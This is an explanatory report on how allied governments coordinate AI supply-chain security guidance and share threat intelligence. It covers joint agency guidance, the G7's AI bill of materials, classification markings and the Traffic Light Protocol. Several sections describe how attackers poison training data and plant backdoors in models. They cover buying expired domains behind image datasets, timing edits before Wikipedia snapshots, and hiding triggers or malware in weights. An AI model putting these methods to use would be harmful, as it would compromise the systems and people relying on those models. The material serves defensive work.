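# How allied governments coordinate AI supply-chain security standards and share threat intelligence

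## What has to be secured, and how allies share warnings

An AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services used to build and run an AI system. Hardly any organisation makes all of these itself, and hardly any country could. A part that an attacker tampers with in one country can therefore end up in a ministry, bank or electricity grid in another. To reduce this shared risk, allied governments negotiate rules about what a supplier has to do or show before a buyer trusts its parts. They also share threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods, their traces or the weaknesses they use, to help one another defend against attacks.

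### Six parts and how each can go wrong

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, published the six-part list with seven foreign agencies and revised the text in March 2026.

A model learns from its training data, so an attacker who slips altered examples into a dataset can make the model less accurate, or make it respond in a chosen way to a particular feature. Security specialists call this data poisoning. Datasets are so large that few buyers will notice the tampering, especially if it happened at the source.

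The model itself is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and an attacker can alter those too. In backdoor poisoning, the altered model behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it. The file that holds the model is a separate hazard, because some common formats can also carry program code that runs when someone loads the file. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, such files were still getting past security checks on popular sharing platforms in 2025. Formats that cannot hold executable code avoid the problem, and the agency sees few drawbacks in them.

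Developers borrow much of their software from code libraries, and one vulnerable library exposes every system that uses it. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. AI accelerator chips come with their own drivers and firmware (the built-in code that starts and controls a device), which give an attacker more to tamper with. The servers and networks around the chips mostly have the same weaknesses as those in any other data centre, but new protocols for machine-to-machine traffic complicate firewall rules, and a mistake in those rules can let an intruder in. A careless cloud host or other outside supplier can lose its customers' data or give an intruder a path into their systems, and the contract may leave it unclear who was responsible for preventing that.

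Buyers can check some of this themselves. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and if the buyer's copy has the same hash as the publisher's, nobody has changed the file on the way. The hash will still match if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data, because the check can't detect problems that arose before publication. For those, the buyer has to rely on the supplier or on someone who has inspected the supplier.

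AI suppliers are often abroad, and so are their own suppliers. For example, a Canadian hospital might buy software for reading scans. An American company may have designed the chips it runs on, a Taiwanese company may have manufactured them on Dutch machines, and a South Korean company may have made the memory. Pax Silica, the US-led coalition launched in December 2025, concerns this part of the chain. A French firm may have adapted the software's model from one that a Chinese laboratory released for free, using libraries that volunteers in a dozen countries maintain. The hospital signs one contract but depends on all of these suppliers, and Canadian inspectors have no authority over most of them.

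### Advice, standards and law

Giving advice is the mildest thing a government can do about such a chain. The Australian guidance is purely advisory. Each organisation assesses its own risks and decides which measures to take, and nobody checks. Agencies like this kind of guidance because they can agree on it without a parliament's approval.

A technical standard is more exact. Its drafters try to write requirements so that two people testing the same product reach the same answer. They often use "must" for what anyone claiming to follow the standard has to do, and "should" for what is only recommended. Following the standard remains voluntary until a law, regulation or contract refers to it. STIX, for example, is a language for describing cyber threats, and TAXII is a protocol for transmitting those descriptions. In *STIX and TAXII Approved as OASIS Standards* (2021), the standards body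 OASIS Open pointed out that full approval meant governments could cite both in procurement and in rules.

The same document can be mandatory for some organizations and voluntary for others. In the United States, the Secretary of Commerce can make standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mandatory for federal agencies. Private companies can choose whether to follow a NIST guide, as Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) explain about their own, *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. A large buyer can also bind its suppliers by contract, without legislation. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests clauses that give the customer audit rights and restrict the supplier's use of customer data for training.

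Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing whether a product meets a requirement. The manufacturer may test its own product and sign a declaration, which is cheap but only as reliable as the manufacturer. Or an independent laboratory may run the tests and issue a certificate, which takes longer and costs more.

A vendor that sells in five countries could face five rounds of testing. Under mutual recognition, each government avoids this repetition by accepting the others' tests or certificates as equal to its own. About thirty countries do this for ordinary IT products, up to a fixed depth of testing, under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Mutual recognition is harder for governments than agreeing on a common text, because each has to trust laboratories it does not supervise. It is harder still for AI, because a certificate describes the version the laboratory examined,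 and developers keep retraining and adjusting their models. The Australian advice is to test every new version before use and to keep testing afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a certificate that lasts for years.

### Who can decide what

Four groupings recur in the cases that follow, and their powers differ a good deal.

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their partnership began with a 1946 agreement between Britain and America on intercepted communications, described in Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance*. According to The Cipher Brief, Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand joined in 1956. The five exchange secrets more freely than any other group of states, but the partnership cannot impose rules on companies, and each member decides what it releases.

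The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group brings together officials from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It can publish common recommendations, but it cannot bind anyone, even its own members.

The European Union can pass laws that bind every company selling in its 27 member states, but it cannot order a national intelligence service to share anything, because the EU treaties leave national security to the members. The EU has a centre that analyses what national services send it, but several member governments are wary of giving the EU a larger role in handling their intelligence, according to Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence*.

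NATO decides by consensus. It can agree on standards for military equipment, and its members exchange classified material over a shared network, but it has no authority over the civilian market where most AI is sold.

Secrets are harder to share in a larger group. Members tend to share only what the least trusted among them can safely receive, a point that Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, takes from the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims. In NATO, for example, some members hold back for fear that Turkey or Hungary might pass material to Russia. The grouping that shares secrets best has no market rules, and the strongest market rules belong to a grouping with no authority over secrets.

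### Four kinds of threat intelligence

Johnson and colleagues sort threat information by type, and four types matter here.

An indicator is a technical trace that a computer can search for, such as a network address, a domain name or the hash of a malicious model file. Software can check a whole network for it without anyone reading a report. But indicators are fragile. A hash matches only exact copies of a file, so it misses a version in which the attacker has changed a single byte, or one that an innocent developer has adapted and republished.

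Descriptions of attackers' methods, usually called tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), stay useful longer because a habit is harder for an attacker to change than an address. A description might explain that a certain group publishes malicious libraries under names that differ by one letter from popular ones. But a person has to read the description and turn it into a defence.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it yet. For example, an AI framework may run hidden code when it opens a file. Warnings about vulnerabilities usually circulate as short security alerts, which are as useful to attackers as to defenders until a fix exists.

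Finished assessments combine many pieces of information to judge who is behind a campaign, what they want, and whom they will probably target next. An assessment that a foreign service is poisoning public datasets could persuade a minister to exclude a supplier, but a network administrator can do very little with it. Assessments are often the hardest of the four to share because they tend to rest on secret sources.

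The aim of sharing warnings is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson and colleagues borrow from the security specialist Tony Sager. They also note that shared logs and scan results can reveal what a defender can detect, and that an attacker who learns this will change methods or targets. Even unclassified warnings therefore tend to come with restrictions.

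### One warning, from Washington to a company in Japan

Suppose an American intelligence agency intercepts messages showing that a foreign intelligence service has put a backdoor into a popular free model. A Japanese electricity company runs that model. The agency has the file's hash, a description of the trigger, and a good idea of who did it.

It begins by classifying the report. The American marking system exists to protect sources, methods and activities, according to *ICD 710* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. An officer then has to mark whether foreigners may see the report, using the options in ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*. NOFORN means that no foreign government receives the information in any form unless the agency that produced it consents. REL TO lists the countries that may have it. DISPLAY ONLY lets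 a foreign official look without keeping a copy. With RELIDO, the producing agency leaves the decision to a designated disclosure officer. A document takes the most protective marking of any of its paragraphs, so one NOFORN paragraph about the intercept makes the whole report NOFORN, including the hash.

Warnings may not reach allies because American staff mark material NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) by default, even when it reveals nothing sensitive. Byman, who interviewed more than 35 current and former officials and experts, found that staff do this because they risk punishment for releasing too much but not for releasing too little. One foreign official told him that intelligence from the official's own service had later turned up with a NOFORN label. The interviews were anonymous and Byman was asking about problems, so they are better evidence of how the system fails than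 of how often. Most interviewees also said they valued what America shared.

Governments can also exclude a partner deliberately and quietly. Just Security likens the arrangement to pipes and valves, because a government that has doubts about a partner on one subject can leave that partner off the list for that subject and keep sharing everything else.

When someone in Washington wants to share intelligence with Tokyo, the agency that collected it has to approve. US guidance gives agencies seven working days to answer a sharing request, but one US official told Byman that in practice it "can be a day, it can be a month", depending largely on how many agencies contributed to the report. A month may be tolerable for an assessment of a rival's intentions, but it is very long for a file hash, since the attacker can replace the file in an afternoon. The delay depends partly on priorities. After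 Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States greatly increased its sharing with Ukraine and other European countries.

Agencies commonly share intelligence through a tearline, a portion of a report that gives the substance "without identifying sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information", according to ODNI's *ICD 209 Tearline Production and Dissemination* (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The American directive also requires every agency to name a contact for tearline requests. In this case the tearline might contain the hash and one sentence saying that the file has a backdoor and recipients should stop using it. The Japanese can act on that, but they cannot easily judge how reliable it is because they do not know whether it rests on an intercept, a laboratory test or a guess. Johnson and colleagues point out that companies exchanging anonymous reports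 have the same problem. Two warnings may seem to confirm each other when both come from one source.

The tearline must then be sent over a secure network. According to Byman, users of the main American network for Secret material can now mark a document as releasable to Japan from a drop-down menu, but Japan has few of the terminals needed to receive it because so many are allocated through NATO. A warning that reaches Tokyo may go no further than one of Japan's five major intelligence agencies, which often do not share with each other.

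None of this has reached the electricity company, and the agency in Tokyo may not simply telephone it. Under originator control, also known as the third party rule, a service that receives intelligence may not pass it on without the consent of the service that supplied it. *Surveillance by intelligence services* describes the rule as the dominant principle of international intelligence cooperation, and Privacy International found it in a 1961 agreement between Britain and America. Governments defend the rule as necessary for receiving any intelligence. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a surveillance case at the European Court of Human Rights, one government argued that states might otherwise refuse to transfer information. That is plausible, but governments also have reason to like the rule because it shields shared intelligence from outside scrutiny, which is why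 Privacy International calls it an obstacle to oversight. The supplier can consent, but Tokyo has to ask and wait for an answer, and it has to ask again if it wants to warn Seoul.

Companies have difficulty with classified warnings because clearances are slow and expensive to obtain. If Washington agrees to an unclassified version for industry, it will usually carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which incident responders use to mark how far a recipient may share something. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, sets out the standard.

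| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are not a classification scheme and have no legal force. They work because a team that ignores them will stop receiving warnings. They can also keep a warning from people who need it, as some of the worked examples show in the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A national cyber agency that receives an AMBER warning may give it to the organisations it serves, if they need it, and should relabel it AMBER+STRICT so that it goes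 no further. The electricity company may not show either version without the source's permission to a contractor it has hired to run its security, or to the firm that sold it the software, even though that firm may be the only one able to replace the model. A careful sender avoids this by adding a line that permits disclosure to security contractors or to a named supplier.

The last step in sharing a warning can be automatic. STIX is a structured language for describing threats in a form computers can read, and TAXII is the protocol that carries those descriptions over an encrypted web connection. Both began at the US Department of Homeland Security before moving to OASIS Open, where an American and an official of Belgium's national response team jointly led the work in 2021. Under OASIS Open's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), a producer keeps a collection of threat data on a server and authorised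 members request it. The specification reserves a place for channels that would push data to subscribers but leaves them for a later version, so the company's software receives the hash when it next requests data. This is quick for indicators, but it helps less with a long written assessment, which a person still has to read, and it does not shorten the weeks an official spends deciding whether to release the hash.

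When the hash arrives, the company first has to find out whether it runs the model. Then it has to decide whether to believe the warning and whether switching the model off would do more harm than leaving it on. The file may be buried in a forecasting product that the company bought from a vendor, who built it on another vendor's work. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to require and keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components, and an equivalent list for AI. Without such a list, the company may receive the warning on time and still not know that it applies.

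## Joint guidance: eight agencies on AI supply-chain risks

The Australian guidance did not at first include the advice to require a component list for AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published the original, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), alone on 16 October 2025. On 5 March 2026, it replaced the original with a longer version that also carried the names of agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

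Agencies call this kind of joint publication co-sealing. One agency drafts a text, others may propose revisions, and those that are satisfied add their names. CISA reported that it had co-sealed more than 90% of its 2024 cybersecurity advisories with partners at home or abroad. Co-sealing does not bind the agency or its country's companies. In the March text, Australia and its partners also disclaim liability for any loss from relying on it.

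### What the partners changed

Outsiders usually see only the final version of a co-sealed text. For this guidance, ASD's ACSC (2026) also published a log of significant changes under the same title. The log lists four new sections.

The first new section, on integrity assessment, covers how sensitive a system's data is, who owns or influences a supplier, and what technical threats the system faces. The agencies add that ownership can change over time. This is the closest they come to addressing suppliers under foreign control, and they name no country or company. The second, on revising risk management, includes a plan for responding to incidents in the AI supply chain. In the other two, the agencies advise organisations to quarantine and test outside data before using it, and to test a model's performance before and during use.

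The log does not attribute any change to a particular country, and a comparison of the two versions shows several changes that the log does not itemise. Some made the advice more demanding. In the March version, the eight agencies tell organisations to require a bill of materials for AI as well as for software, and to make sure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. Other changes softened the advice. The Australians had written that open-source models and datasets from public websites can increase the risks, whereas the eight agencies wrote that pre-trained models and third-party datasets are beneficial but can bring existing compromises with them.

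The statistics became vaguer too. In October the figures were around 65% of organisations for AI-related data leaks and around 25% for data poisoning. By March these had become "the majority of surveyed organisations" and "several organisations". The change may have been diplomatic, but it is also better practice, since survey respondents do not represent all organisations. The partners also dropped a claim that tools for detecting malware hidden in models had proved effective against certain types, and advised users to assess such tools for themselves.

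### Training data

For data, the agencies consider prevention more effective than detection. The new quarantine advice is to store outside data on isolated machines, scan it automatically, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. This will catch ordinary malware and obvious tampering, but will probably miss a poisoned example that looks like all the others.

The March text explains such poisoning only briefly and refers readers to *AI Data Security* (2025), an earlier joint sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the pictures stay on other people's websites. When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's version. The sheet estimates that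 buying enough control to poison a dataset costs roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 for one called COYO-700M. To guard against this, the dataset's curator can record a hash of every item when listing it, so that downloaders can discard anything that no longer matches. This doesn't catch items that were already bad when they were listed.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before the snapshot, which preserves the edit even if a volunteer removes it from the page minutes later. According to an industry analysis that the NSA cites, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could take its snapshot in random order, or freeze edits long enough for someone to review them. Both defences depend on reviewers recognising malicious edits,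 and some edits look valid to a person but still affect a machine.

Data scraped from the open web is harder still to verify, because it has no curator and no original version to hash. The NSA and its partners suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data carefully not to use it for now.

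After taking in data, an organisation can keep a signed record of every change and abort a training run if the record fails a check. This catches later tampering, including by the organisation's own staff. Developers can also remove statistical outliers, or add enough clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones, which works only if there are few poisoned examples. The sheet offers a rule of thumb that a slow decline in a model's accuracy probably reflects new conditions, while a sudden drop is more likely to be sabotage. A backdoor would not reduce accuracy until someone triggered it.

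The NSA and its partners also suggest that buyers require a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this assurance much weaker, because a supplier who has never checked for poisoned data can sign honestly.

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), an Atlantic Council paper published a month before the first Australian version, compared the risks to AI data with existing security practice. It found that familiar controls such as encryption and access restrictions could deal with many of them, but not with poisoned training data or backdoors in models. For those, it pointed to emerging research on filtering data and testing models. The NSA and its partners largely agree. They call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods.

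### Models and software

The model measures in the March guidance, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, each address a different part of the problem. Safe file formats stop hidden code from running when someone loads a model, and checksums prove only that the file matches its source, so neither reveals bad behaviour in the model's weights.

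Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among a model's weights, which antivirus software may not scan. Pruning the model (removing some of its weights), compressing it or training it further can break up the hidden code, but often makes the model perform somewhat worse. A buyer has to verify the file's checksum before making these changes, because the altered file will no longer match the publisher's checksum.

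Testing a model's performance against reference data detects a loss of accuracy, whether from poisoning or age. It is weak against backdoors, and the agencies warn that the comparison is invalid if someone has also poisoned the reference data. Monitoring a model's inputs and outputs may reveal a backdoor, but only after an attacker has used it. Another option is to train several models on different data and investigate when their outputs differ. This needs more computing power and fails if all the datasets contain the same poisoned data.

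The most thorough measure is a reproducible build, in which the developer publishes the components and instructions, and the user assembles the model and checks that it matches the developer's. For a large model, this would mean repeating the training, which few buyers could afford. The March version also recommends models that can output an account of their decision-making, as reasoning models do. This seems a weak safeguard against tampering, because the account comes from the same model that may have been tampered with.

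The software advice is mostly conventional. Scanning and testing find recognisable kinds of malicious or faulty code. A bill of materials helps an organisation find components with known vulnerabilities, but not unreported flaws. Checksums do not protect a developer who downloads an impostor library with a nearly identical name, because the impostor's file matches its own checksum. Running software with only the permissions it needs limits the damage if the other measures fail, though it does not detect problems.

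### Hardware and outside services

The guidance lists eight measures for data and eleven for models, each with its own heading. Its advice on hardware is three sentences long and almost unchanged from October. The first piece of advice is to treat hardware "like any other integrated technology". The guidance also advises organisations to accept only signed drivers and firmware, keep logs, put management traffic on a separate network, and use verified boot, in which a device checks the signature on its start-up code before running it.

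These steps catch firmware that an intruder has replaced, but would not catch a flaw in firmware the manufacturer signed or a malicious circuit in the chip. The agencies reason that AI systems use broadly similar hardware to other systems, which is fair for firmware and networks. But they do not discuss counterfeit chips, where chips come from, or what a buyer should do if one country makes nearly all of them.

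The main tools for managing outside services are investigation beforehand and a contract afterwards. Besides audit rights and limits on training, the agencies suggest clauses on where a cloud provider keeps data and on continuity of service. A contract can assign responsibility for a breach, but the customer will often learn of one only if the supplier notices and reports it. Small customers may also be unable to negotiate special terms with a large cloud company. Sherman recommends looking further up the chain, under the slogan "Know Your Supplier". His example is a university website that offers test datasets, where a careful user would find out whether the university made the datasets or lets strangers upload anything they like.

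### Who signed

Agencies had been co-sealing advice on AI security for more than two years by then, in groups of very different sizes.

| Guidance | Countries | For the United States | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI development, November 2023 | 18 | CISA, NSA, FBI | Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland |
| AI data security, May 2025 | 4: Australia, New Zealand, UK, US | NSA, CISA, FBI | None |
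| AI supply chains, March 2026 | 8 | NSA | None |
| Agentic AI, May 2026 | 5: the Five Eyes | NSA, CISA | None |

The British led the 2023 guidelines with CISA, and NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists the signatories. All eight countries in the March 2026 group had signed in 2023. Ten countries signed in 2023 but not in 2026: Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Norway and all six EU signatories.

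The March text gives no reason for any absence, and an agency may be missing only because nobody asked it. Canada did not sign the 2025 data sheet but joined the next two texts. There are also signs that European agencies have not withdrawn from joint guidance in general. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security joined an earlier Australian-led guide to using AI (CISA, 2024), and the March reading list includes advice from the French cyber agency. In July 2026 the Dutch cyber agency issued a guide to handling vulnerability reports with American, British and Japanese agencies, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*. Still, no EU agency signed any of the three most recent AI texts in the table, so a European company has less reason to treat them as its own government's advice.

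CISA's absence in March is odd because advising civilian organisations is its job, while NSA (2026) describes its own cybersecurity focus as national security systems and the defence industry. But both agencies signed *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, another Australian-led text, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It covers AI systems that act with little human supervision. Its practices for managing third-party components extend the March advice to a technology that the eight agencies had mostly left to other sources. Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the March guidance but not this one.

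Neither CISA nor the FBI signed the March 2026 guidance, which shows that the group can produce advice without its usual American leaders. In *Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?*, Canbaz, Otal and colleagues (2025) mapped the signatures on nine joint advisories about cyber attacks, issued between November 2024 and August 2025. CISA and the FBI had signed all nine, and the researchers warned that coordination could suffer if such central agencies retreated. They acknowledge that taking the advisories from CISA's own archive makes CISA look more central than it might otherwise. Warnings about live attacks may be harder to produce without the two agencies than general guidance, because such warnings depend on who has the intelligence.

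### Advice that nobody has to follow

Security specialists criticised the 2023 guidelines almost immediately. Chris Hughes of the security company Endor Labs, also a fellow at CISA, told TechFinitive that the largest challenge was getting anyone to follow voluntary guidance. He doubted that it would help organisations whose security was already decent. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at AppOmni, found the guidance vague about practical action, and AppleInsider dismissed it as common sense without firm action points.

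The same objection applies to the March guidance. Eight agencies can sign only what none of them opposes, and the guidance sets no passing score for performance tests and no minimum evidence that vendors must supply. However, the partners added more than they removed, according to the change log, which suggests that they did not simply dilute the guidance. Additions are easy to accept when nobody has to enforce them, so they are better evidence that the agencies agree on good practice than that any of them would commit resources to imposing it.

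In its favour, the guidance went from one country's text to eight countries' advice in under five months. It also gives buyers common questions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says it is meant to inform what organisations ask and require of vendors, and most of the risks come with a key question, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A vendor that is asked this in Ottawa, Seoul and Canberra can prepare one answer. The agencies also label most of the attacks with codes from a NIST catalogue, so buyers in different countries can be sure they mean the same attack. Sherman had worried that countries would accidentally create friction by writing rules around inconsistent ideas of "AI data", and a shared vocabulary should reduce that risk. However, buyers still have no common scale for comparing vendors' answers.

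There is no known evidence that the guidance has changed how buyers or vendors behave, but this may only be because companies seldom announce whose advice they follow. The nearest thing to uptake is in Australia's Information Security Manual, a collection of recommended controls. According to *ISM September 2025 changes* (2025), ASD's ACSC added a control recommending that organisations store AI models in a format that does not allow arbitrary code to run, but this was a month before the first version of the guidance, so it can't be a result of it. The manual's June 2026 edition goes further on AI, though many of its AI controls date from earlier releases, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*.

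## A common ingredients list: the G7's SBOM for AI

In March the eight agencies advised organisations to require a bill of materials for AI. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of what such a bill should contain. France, Germany and Italy, whose agencies had not signed the March guidance, helped write the list, and CISA returned to represent the United States.

An SBOM is a nested list of the components in a program, the components inside those, and so on. An organisation can search its SBOMs for a flawed code library instead of asking every vendor. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 other agencies co-wrote, the recipient of an SBOM should be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect a product if the flawed component is not listed. That conclusion is safe only if the list is complete.

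CISA and its partners let an ordinary SBOM omit files that are not code, which arguably include a model's weights, the most important part of an AI system. An SBOM for AI, sometimes called an AIBOM, adds the models and the datasets behind them.

### How the G7 agreed on it

The working group dates from 2024, when Italy held the G7 presidency. At a meeting in Ottawa in May 2025, its members endorsed a "Food for Thought" paper on the subject, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting*. The partners published it that June as *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which explains why such a list would help and outlines what it might cover, but leaves the individual fields for later.

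Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) led that later work, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The notice of publication from France's ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), credits the two agencies with negotiating the result. Experts from all the members met online and in person, and added or dropped groups of fields by consensus.

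The working group considered a field for autonomy, meaning how much an AI system decides without a person. It thought the field could help an organisation judge how much damage a compromised system might do, which matters more as companies deploy AI agents. But the members left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety rules.

Like the March guidance, the text is not binding. The agencies write that the elements "do not create requirements, standards, or legislation", although EU law will separately require some suppliers to keep similar records. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis says it still expects the list to have some influence through contracts, insurance questionnaires and government purchasing.

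Allan Friedman, who led SBOM work in the US government until July 2025, called the G7 document good but misnamed. "These aren't the minimum elements," he told CyberScoop in *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, because nobody has to include them. The same objection would apply to the general SBOM elements from CISA and its partners, who write that those create no new requirements either. His more serious complaint, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* (2026), is that many of the groups of fields are "hard to measure or even hard to define" in a way that would work across organisations.

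### Seven clusters

The G7 agencies call each group of fields a cluster.

| Cluster | Fields | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list, when, with which tool, and the author's signature |
| System | 9 | The system's parts, how data moves between them, and its intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, producer, hash, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, hash, sensitivity and licence |
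| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

That makes 50 fields, though Friedman and his colleague Nick Leiserson count 48 in a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit. Some fields are precise. A timestamp, for example, has a standard format that a program can check. Others are open-ended. One vendor could fill in "security controls" with the word "encryption" and another with a link to a forty-page policy.

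### Six fields that trace a component

A few of the fields do most of the work when an organisation has to find a bad component.

An **identifier** is a string that a program can look up in a database. It works better for searching than a model's name, which people may shorten, reuse or misspell. The G7 working group recommends common schemes such as Package-URL and asks SBOM authors to include every identifier they know. Including them all helps because a warning and a vendor's list may use different schemes.

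The list has to give the model's hash and the algorithm that produced it, because different algorithms produce different hashes for the same file. The working group allows the hash to cover the weights, the model file or other related files, so two honest vendors with the same model could publish hashes that don't match. For datasets, the list has a field for the hash but none for the algorithm.

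The **producer** is the organisation that made the model and the one to contact when something is wrong with it. The G7 text allows several producers for one model, since one company may have trained it and another adjusted it. In July, CISA and its partners, including five of the other agencies behind the G7 text, allowed only one producer per component in the general SBOM. A vendor could satisfy both rules by listing the original and adjusted models as separate components.

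A model's lineage is the record of the earlier models it came from. A company may have fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further for a particular task) or distilled one (trained a new model on its outputs). Either way, the new model has a new hash, so lineage is the main way to find models related to a bad one. The G7 list has no separate field for lineage. It belongs under "model description", along with the model's abilities and limitations, where a vendor may well write it as ordinary prose. Vendors can also record it under "dependency relationship", which covers software largely derived from other software and is easier for a program to search.

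The list should give a dataset's sources, who created it, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, buyers can find the models trained on it. The dataset's hash helps them check that the listed version is the poisoned one. If an image dataset is a list of web addresses, the hash has to cover the images too.

**Signature.** The list's author signs it digitally so that a recipient can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. A signature doesn't prove that the entries are true. The author may not be the producer, and when a software vendor writes the list for a model it downloaded, the signature covers only what the vendor believed about that model.

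### An invented search

In a hypothetical case, Canada's cyber agency discovers that a popular base model (a general model that other companies adapt) contains a hidden trigger, and sends its allies the model's identifier and hash. Germany and Japan together have 100 government systems that might use the model or something built on it, so they search each system's AI SBOM.

| What the search finds | Systems | What the allies now know |
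|---|---|---|
| The same hash | 12 | These systems contain the bad model |
| A different hash, but a lineage that leads back to the bad model | 31 | These systems may have inherited the trigger |
| A remote model with no published hash | 57 | Nothing yet |

The allies can replace the 12 exact copies at once. The 31 descendants need more work because fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor, so someone has to test each model or replace it as a precaution. A search by hash alone would have found only 12 of these 43 systems, or 28%. The lineage search depends on every company in the chain having kept a record. If one vendor fine-tuned the bad model and did not mention where it came from, the search would miss that vendor's version and everything other companies built on it.

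The other 57 systems send their questions over the internet to a model on another company's computers, so neither the ministry nor its software vendor has ever held the file. They are right under the G7 text to enter the hash as unknown, but this means the number of affected systems could be anything from 12 to 100.

The allies can reduce the 57 by asking the companies that run the models. The G7 list has a field for data flow, which should show the outside services that each system calls. Suppose it shows that the 57 systems depend on only five providers, which serve 30, 14, 8, 3 and 2 of them. Calls to the two largest providers could then settle 44 cases. Suppose the largest replies that none of its models descends from the bad one, and the second replies that one of its models does and that 6 of the 14 systems it serves use that model. The allies would then have 49 systems to replace or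 test, 38 that the providers have cleared, and 13 still unknown.

Neither provider had to publish its training methods to give that answer. But the ministries need a contract that obliges a provider to reply, preferably by a deadline, and they have to trust the reply. A provider could make this routine by publishing a signed list for every version of its model, which customers could link to from their own lists. It would have to publish new lists often, because providers can change the model behind a service without changing the service's name. CISA and its partners warn that issuing a new SBOM for every change to a cloud service could overwhelm providers and customers, and suggest letting customers' software request a snapshot.

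For the last 13 systems, the allies could send the trigger to the remote models and see how they respond. A strange response would be strong evidence, but a normal one would prove much less because the provider might filter out the trigger before it reaches the model. Canada would have to share the trigger itself for this test, and it might be unwilling to if the description came from a secret source.

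### Missing and unreliable entries

Many real lists would be less complete than the invented ones. Many of the largest AI developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets, as Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in their IST memo *Driving AI Transparency*. The fields that matter most for tracing will therefore often be empty for the models most people use.

They keep the fields and make vendors record the gaps. For SBOMs in general, CISA and its partners also require the author to state whether a missing entry is unknown or withheld, and they let a buyer treat the list as incomplete if the author withholds essential information. The G7 text has an entry for "unknown" but none for "withheld". It is meant to supplement the general elements, though, so a vendor that follows both should make the distinction. The buyer then knows whether the vendor has the missing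 information and can be pressed for it.

Pressure has not always worked, even when a government had the power to apply it. As part of a rule against Chinese and Russian technology, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring importers of certain vehicle electronics to file a bill of materials every year. Companies objected that the information was sensitive. According to Morgan Lewis, the final rule, which took effect in March 2025, required them only to certify that they had investigated their supply chains and to keep documents that the department could request. The compromise protects secrets and still lets officials get answers in an emergency, but customers can't search the information themselves.

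Entries can also be wrong. Many will come from automated tools, because writing them by hand is slow. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a 2024 trial at a large multinational software company, in which automated collection from websites and online databases filled 40% of the fields for other companies' models. That would save a good deal of labour, but a person would still have to fill in the other 60% or leave them blank.

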